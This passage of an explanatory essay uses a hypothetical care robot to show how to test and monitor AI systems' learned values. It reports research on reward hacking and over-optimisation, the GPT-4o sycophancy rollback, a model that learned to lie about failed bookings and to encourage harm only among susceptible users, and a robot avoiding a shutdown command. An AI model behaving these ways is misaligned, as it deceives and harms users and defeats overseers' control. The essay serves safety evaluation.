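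Designers can use the benchmark as a pattern for their own tests. The care company might notice that clients who want the robot to phone a relative nearly always have a daughter living nearby. These clients may want a relative, or they may want someone who lives close. The company should then look for the few clients whose relatives live far away, or ask some clients what they would want if their daughter moved. A handful of such cases can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and a client follows whichever is true 90 per cent of the time. When the explanations predict different choices, one client's choice makes the explanation it supports nine times as likely as the other, and a second choice supporting the same explanation makes it 81 times as likely.

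Training a model on one value can also change its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four language models on one value at a time and measured how their support for 66 values shifted. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the patterns of activity inside the model when it applied the values was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.45). They also cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Someone who trains a robot to be considerate therefore can't tell from a list of values which others will change, and has to retest values such as honesty and caution.

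The form of a test can also affect which values a model appears to favour. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same conflicts between values as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with software tools. All four models they compared, including GPT-5.4, ranked values differently in the two forms. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since an AI judge had to interpret what the models did in the tasks. The software that connected a model to its tools also changed which values the model favoured. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for watching a robot handle a staged fall with its actual software and a working phone.

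### Comparing reward functions directly

If the system has an explicit reward function, the designers can examine that instead of waiting for it to produce a bad decision. They can't simply subtract one function's numbers from another's, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC that allows for this:

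1. Adjust both functions to remove potential shaping, the rewards that cancel out along any route.
2. Choose a range of situations and actions, and calculate the correlation ρ (rho) between the two functions' rewards across that range.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance:

distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 if the functions differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

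The patient's two candidate reward functions show how much the second step matters. For doctors A, B, C and D, the function that rewards explanation gives scores of 10, 3, 10 and 3, and the one that rewards family medicine gives 10, −2, −10 and 18. These are one-off choices, so the first step has no effect. If the designer compares the functions only on A and B, the doctors in the patient's log, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Across all four doctors, the correlation is −0.37 and the distance is 0.83. A designer who measures distance only on familiar situations will therefore miss important disagreements about new ones.

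Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) developed a family of measures called STARC. These also remove the other change that behaviour can't reveal, in which reward moves between an action's possible outcomes. They then put both functions on a common scale before measuring the distance between them. Their advantage is that a small distance guarantees that a system pursuing one function can't do very badly by the other, while a large distance guarantees that such a system could. These guarantees apply to a particular environment, though, and calculating the distance requires knowing what actions lead to in that environment.

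Neither measure solves the main problem, which is that nobody has the client's true reward function to compare with. Researchers can test on simulated people, whose values they chose themselves. With real people, the care company could train the system twice, on different halves of a client's records or under two behavioural models, and measure the distance between the results. A large distance would show that the data and assumptions don't establish what she values, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because both functions could contain the same mistake. Functions that are close on ordinary days could also differ in the extreme situations that a system might seek out once it starts acting on one of them.

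In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest set of questions that could establish whether a system's values are close enough to a person's, much as a driving test uses a few manoeuvres to check whether somebody can drive. Their method is easiest to follow when both sets of values are weighted sums of the same known features. Each choice that the person considers right rules out some possible weights. Many choices rule out only weights that other choices already exclude, so the designer can drop them and use the rest as the test.

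A commuter can test a navigation app's learned values with only two questions. Suppose the app recommends the quiet road over the main road whenever the extra time is below some limit, and the commuter's own limit is 7.5 minutes. If the app recommends the quiet road at a delay of 7 minutes and the main road at 8, its limit must lie between 7 and 8. Its worst mistake would then leave the commuter worse off by the equivalent of half a minute. Asking about delays of 2 or 20 minutes wouldn't help, since any sensible app gets those right.

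This works because the app follows a single limit. If it also gave weight to scenery, or had just memorised popular routes, it could pass both questions and still send the driver the wrong way in the rain. Brown and colleagues' exact results also assume a system that reliably acts on its reward function. They tried approximate tests too, in small grid worlds and a driving simulation, and showed that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments. A large neural network may not meet those conditions. Unless a designer can show that it does, they should use a short test to find faults, not to rule them out. It still helps, in any test, to choose questions close to the person's limit.

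### Asking people whether they endorse the result

The care company could also show each client what the system has inferred about her and ask whether she agrees. This is the most direct test if the designers aim to capture clients' considered judgment. If they aim to improve how people feel, a client's disagreement is weaker evidence of a mistake.

When people are asked whether an AI model's advice reflects their values, their answers may depend on more than those values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted a model's advice to people's scores on a questionnaire about 19 values. They decided against asking users this question because personalisation might also change other qualities of the writing, which would affect the replies. They used an AI rater to judge which values each piece of advice expressed, and compared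 its ratings with people's questionnaire scores.

One study checked its AI rater against 51 people. They read ten pieces of advice, half of them adapted to favour two particular values, and scored from 1 to 6 how strongly each piece expressed various values. Scores for the targeted values averaged 4.44 for ordinary advice and 4.62 for adapted advice, while scores for other values stayed almost the same. Readers could detect the change, but it was small. The AI rater's scores correlated with theirs at 0.48, which is high enough to compare methods but too low to determine which values a single answer expresses. The study measured whether people could see a value in the text, but not whether they wanted to be advised that way.

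People tend to accept plausible descriptions of themselves. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality profile, which each believed had been written for them individually. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. People can also accept altered versions of their own moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of the answers people had just given to a survey about moral questions. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

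A client's "yes, that's me" is weak evidence unless she would have said no to a page about someone else. The company can test this by giving her two pages, one the system wrote for her and one it wrote for a client of similar age and health, without saying which is which. To avoid deceiving her, it should tell her in advance that one belongs to someone else. Suppose 60 clients take part and 54 accept their own page. If 51 also accept the other person's, the result is nearly worthless as evidence, but if only 18 do, the system has learned something specific about them. The company can also ask clients to pick out their own page. If they all guessed, about 30 would be right, and seldom more than 38.

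The wording of the pages matters as much as the comparison. It's much easier to disagree with "If you fall and tell the robot not to call anyone, it will phone your daughter anyway" than with "You value both safety and independence," which almost everybody would accept. The company should include decisions close to the client's limit, as in the commuter's test. It should also ask which line she would most like to change, because she can object more easily to a line than if she is asked whether the page is right. After she changes it, the company should stage the situation again to check that the robot behaves differently.

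The company should also look at which clients reject their pages. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests, the adapted advice fitted least well for people who put achievement, power or wealth first, perhaps because the models lean towards caution and concern for others. Pages for clients like these may describe them as kinder and more careful than they are. Some will sign because they feel flattered, so the company should also compare the page with what the client does.

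## Watching what happens when a system acts on learned values

Suppose the care company's robot writes its own medication reminders. It writes several drafts, a reward model scores them, and the robot shows the client the one with the highest score. Most drafts are worth 0 to 10 points to the client, and the reward model scores these perfectly. But the reward model has also learned that clients like reassurance, so it gives 11 points to any draft that says a missed dose doesn't matter. One draft in 100 says this, and those drafts are worth 0 points to the client.

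A test on held-out drafts would find the reward model right 99 per cent of the time. How well it works in use depends on how many drafts the robot chooses from:

| Drafts to choose from | Chance of showing a worthless draft | Average score from the reward model | Average value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 11.0 | 0.1 |

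The reward model occasionally gives a worthless draft a top score, and the robot always picks such a draft if there is one. The more drafts the robot searches, the more likely it is to find one. Choosing from about ten drafts is best for the client. With more drafts, the reminders get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### How far a system can push a reward model

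Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and used the large one to score the results. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the language model's answers rose at first, then fell.

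When the system generated many answers and kept the best, the large model's score followed a simple formula:

score = d × (α − βd)

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's new answers and its original ones, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the system. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

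More data and larger reward models reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original answers did no more than stopping earlier would have. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length when longer answers are no longer better.

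Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support:

best achievable gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the designer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, optimising further brings no gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula closely matched how the gain depends on M. It implies that this 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. A formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the returns clearly diminish, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

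Both studies used a reward model in place of people, so they leave out the mistakes people make when rating. They also had a trustworthy score to check against, whereas a company in normal operation mostly sees the score that keeps rising.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors in the reward to see when a model would begin to exploit them. One AI judge scored answers on their merits, and another added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between training steps 68 and 478. In one run, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a healthcare test from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

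Exploitation tended to start sooner when the irrelevant feature often appeared in good answers. This is a concern for the care company because good reminders are often reassuring.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

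OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

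The company's checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | OpenAI took this as a reason to launch |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the behaviour felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

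The user trial failed because it could not provide an independent check. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

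OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These are the company's own accounts and include no measurements. The update combined several changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery.

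### Manipulating the few who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model can behave badly only with people who reward it for doing so. This failure is harder to notice than an update that flatters everybody.

Researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and trained it further over several rounds on ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist. In another, they asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see that it had. When all the users rewarded whatever pleased them at the time, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and violence, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

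The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98 per cent rewarded sound advice. The text describing each user hinted at which kind they were, for example by mentioning that they depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2 per cent and behave properly with everyone else, which earned it the most reward because it pleased both groups.

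The obvious safeguards performed poorly:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Making standard safety data up to 75 per cent of the training data | Harmful behaviour fell little, but scores on safety benchmarks improved |
| Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data | This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking users out of their trips |
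| Testing for flattery and toxicity with public benchmarks | With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the scores looked the same as before training |

Williams and colleagues designed how the susceptible users would respond, so the study doesn't show how common such people are. A system can learn this behaviour only if some users reward harm and it can recognise them, but both conditions seem likely for an assistant that remembers its users. The risk is lower with paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

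Random checks can easily miss the problem. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none from those users. The reviewer must read about 150 conversations to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

### When the system changes the person

A system that people use every day can also change what they want, then learn from the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100. After seeing some he becomes a believer and rates it at +100. Over ten days, counting each day without them as zero, the best plan depends on which Bob does the rating:

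| Whose values count | Show them every day | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

A recommender system that plans ahead to maximise clicks uses the middle row, because each click reflects what Bob wants that day. Such a system can get more clicks by converting him, even if nobody intended that. Carroll and colleagues think that training on people's ratings after a conversation comes closest to the last row, where the incentive to change Bob is even stronger.

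Relying on Bob's starting values can trap him, although it seems safer. If he already believes the theories when the system learns his values, it will keep showing them to him even if he begins to have doubts. Regular retraining may not help, because if the system has kept him convinced, he will say again that he wants more.

Planning only a day or two ahead would remove the gain from converting Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, earns clicks immediately but damages the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

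The numbers can't show whether a change is bad. The same table could describe a student who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. AI can also change beliefs in the opposite direction from Bob's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months.

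Their own paper examines how an assistant might hold people back while the world changes. In their mathematical model, three things happen at each step:

1. The person's values move towards those that suit their circumstances, at a rate w.
2. The assistant pulls the person towards its picture of their values, with strength α.
3. The assistant updates that picture to match the person's current values, at a rate λ (lambda).

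If circumstances change at a steady speed, the person's values end up behind by:

lag in steps = (α + λ)/(λ × w)

| Assistant | α | λ | Person's lag when w is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no influence | 0 | any | 20 steps |
| Updates quickly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 steps |
| Updates at the paper's default rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| Updates slowly | 0.1 | 0.02 | 120 steps |

At the default rate, the assistant is only 10 steps behind the person, who is 40 steps behind their circumstances. If the company compared the assistant only with its user, the assistant would look fairly up to date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because people keep using an assistant that agrees with them.

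These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people. They depend on the assumptions that each set of circumstances has values that suit it, and that the assistant pulls people towards their past values. An assistant that challenged its users could have the opposite effect. Still, the formula gives designers a good reason to update an influential assistant often.

### Should earlier, current or later values count?

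Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose values should count, and find that each either risks letting the system influence people in unwanted ways or prevents it from doing much at all. Their most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would judge the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, the only option this rule allows is inaction.

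Current values are the most sensible default, because the person can explain them and has to live with the result. But a limit someone set for moments when they expected to choose badly deserves some protection. Alice's assistant could wait a day before lifting hers, so that she could still change her mind, but not on an impulse.

Later approval is useful for discovering mistakes, but it is weak evidence for a change the system itself produced. The care company can reduce the problem by asking clients in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. A client might be happy for the robot to encourage her to go out more, but not to persuade her to see less of her daughter. If she later approves of something she ruled out, the company should look into what changed her mind before treating her approval as a success.

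### Staying uncertain about what people want

A system can also treat the values it learns as provisional. It does this in the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, now usually called assistance games. The assistant keeps learning from what the person does, including any corrections. It gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what they want and not on the rating they give.

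For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant could see what the person did but not the plan of the house. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block, it could work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

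Laidlaw and colleagues needed a good model of how people build, and models that assumed near-perfect players predicted real people badly. They also knew exactly what counted as success, matching the plan, but nobody has such a plan for a client's values.

The main objection to assistance games is that what an assistant concludes from an action depends on the behavioural model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that it depends on everything the model says the person might have done, as well as on what they did. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that a client wants it to phone her daughter after a fall, and she tells it not to call:

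| Assumed chance of refusing if she wants calls | Assumed chance of refusing if she doesn't | Robot's certainty that she wants calls after one refusal | After ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 31% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 83% | 96% |

In the last row, the designers assumed that people who want help are often too embarrassed to accept it. The robot updates its probabilities correctly, but each time she refuses, it becomes more certain that she wants help, so its uncertainty at the start doesn't protect her.

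Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found in simulations that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something the person cares about. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more, so including too many features is safer than including too few. They also suggest a way to detect an incomplete model. A robot that always adopts the reward function that best explains its orders should nearly always obey the first one. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey anyway.

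*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the error is in the robot's reward function. In a simple game, a person can gain at most 2 points, but in 5 per cent of games a programming error makes the robot lose them 50, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. A shutdown command that the robot could ignore didn't help, because its faulty reward function gave it no reason to stop. Forcing the robot to obey let the person gain 0.9 points on average, until Carey gave the robot a way to avoid receiving the command. The care company should therefore make "stop" work independently of anything the robot has learned, and check that the robot can't get around it.

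*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function, even though it leaves open which one. The original definition also treats that function as fixed, so it doesn't describe Bob or Alice. Assistance games still seem a better starting point than maximising ratings, provided designers remember that a system can be unsure which of the listed possibilities is right without allowing for the list itself being wrong.

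### A monitoring routine

Once its robots are in people's homes, the care company could use a routine like this:

| What to measure | How often | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's scores and fresh human ratings of the same actions | Daily for a week after any update, then weekly | If scores rise while ratings stay flat or fall in two checks running, restore the previous version and retrain the reward model |
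| Conversations with isolated, confused or very dependent clients | The same | If the robot has deceived a client or encouraged harm even once, withdraw the feature |
| Refusals, and clients who stop using the robot | Weekly | If a client keeps refusing something the robot is sure she wants, make it ask her every time and recheck the behavioural model |
| What clients think a month later of what the robot did | Monthly | If many regret what they first rated highly, stop training on immediate ratings |
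| The values of a new sample of clients, and of similar people without a robot | Every three months | If both groups change, retrain. If only clients change, stop training on their new data until the cause is clear |

These intervals are judgments that the company should adjust. OpenAI's problem became clear within two days of full release, which supports daily checks at first. The company can survey clients less often than quarterly if their values barely change between surveys, and more often if they change a lot. It should also survey a client again after a hospital stay, a house move or a bereavement.

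The comparison with people who have no robot is the only measurement in the table that can separate the robot's influence from changes in the wider world. The company can make this comparison by supplying robots in random order and surveying people on the waiting list. Suppose half of each group supports phoning relatives at the start, and three months later support is 62 per cent among clients and 53 per cent on the waiting list. With 400 people in each group, a gap of more than 7 points would rarely occur by chance, so the robot has probably changed some clients' minds. Retraining on their new answers would build that influence into the next version.

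The people who rate the robot's actions shouldn't see the reward model's scores, and the company should never train on their ratings. Otherwise the ratings would become another target and no longer be an independent check. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring actions as well as a random sample, and look for any feature that is spreading among them. Wang and colleagues used a similar sign, together with a growing gap between the two scores, to determine when exploitation began.

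The company should set its thresholds before launch and give the decision to withdraw to someone whose job doesn't depend on how much clients use the robot. It also needs a fallback, which for reminders could be a fixed message written by a nurse that the robot can show while engineers restore the earlier version.
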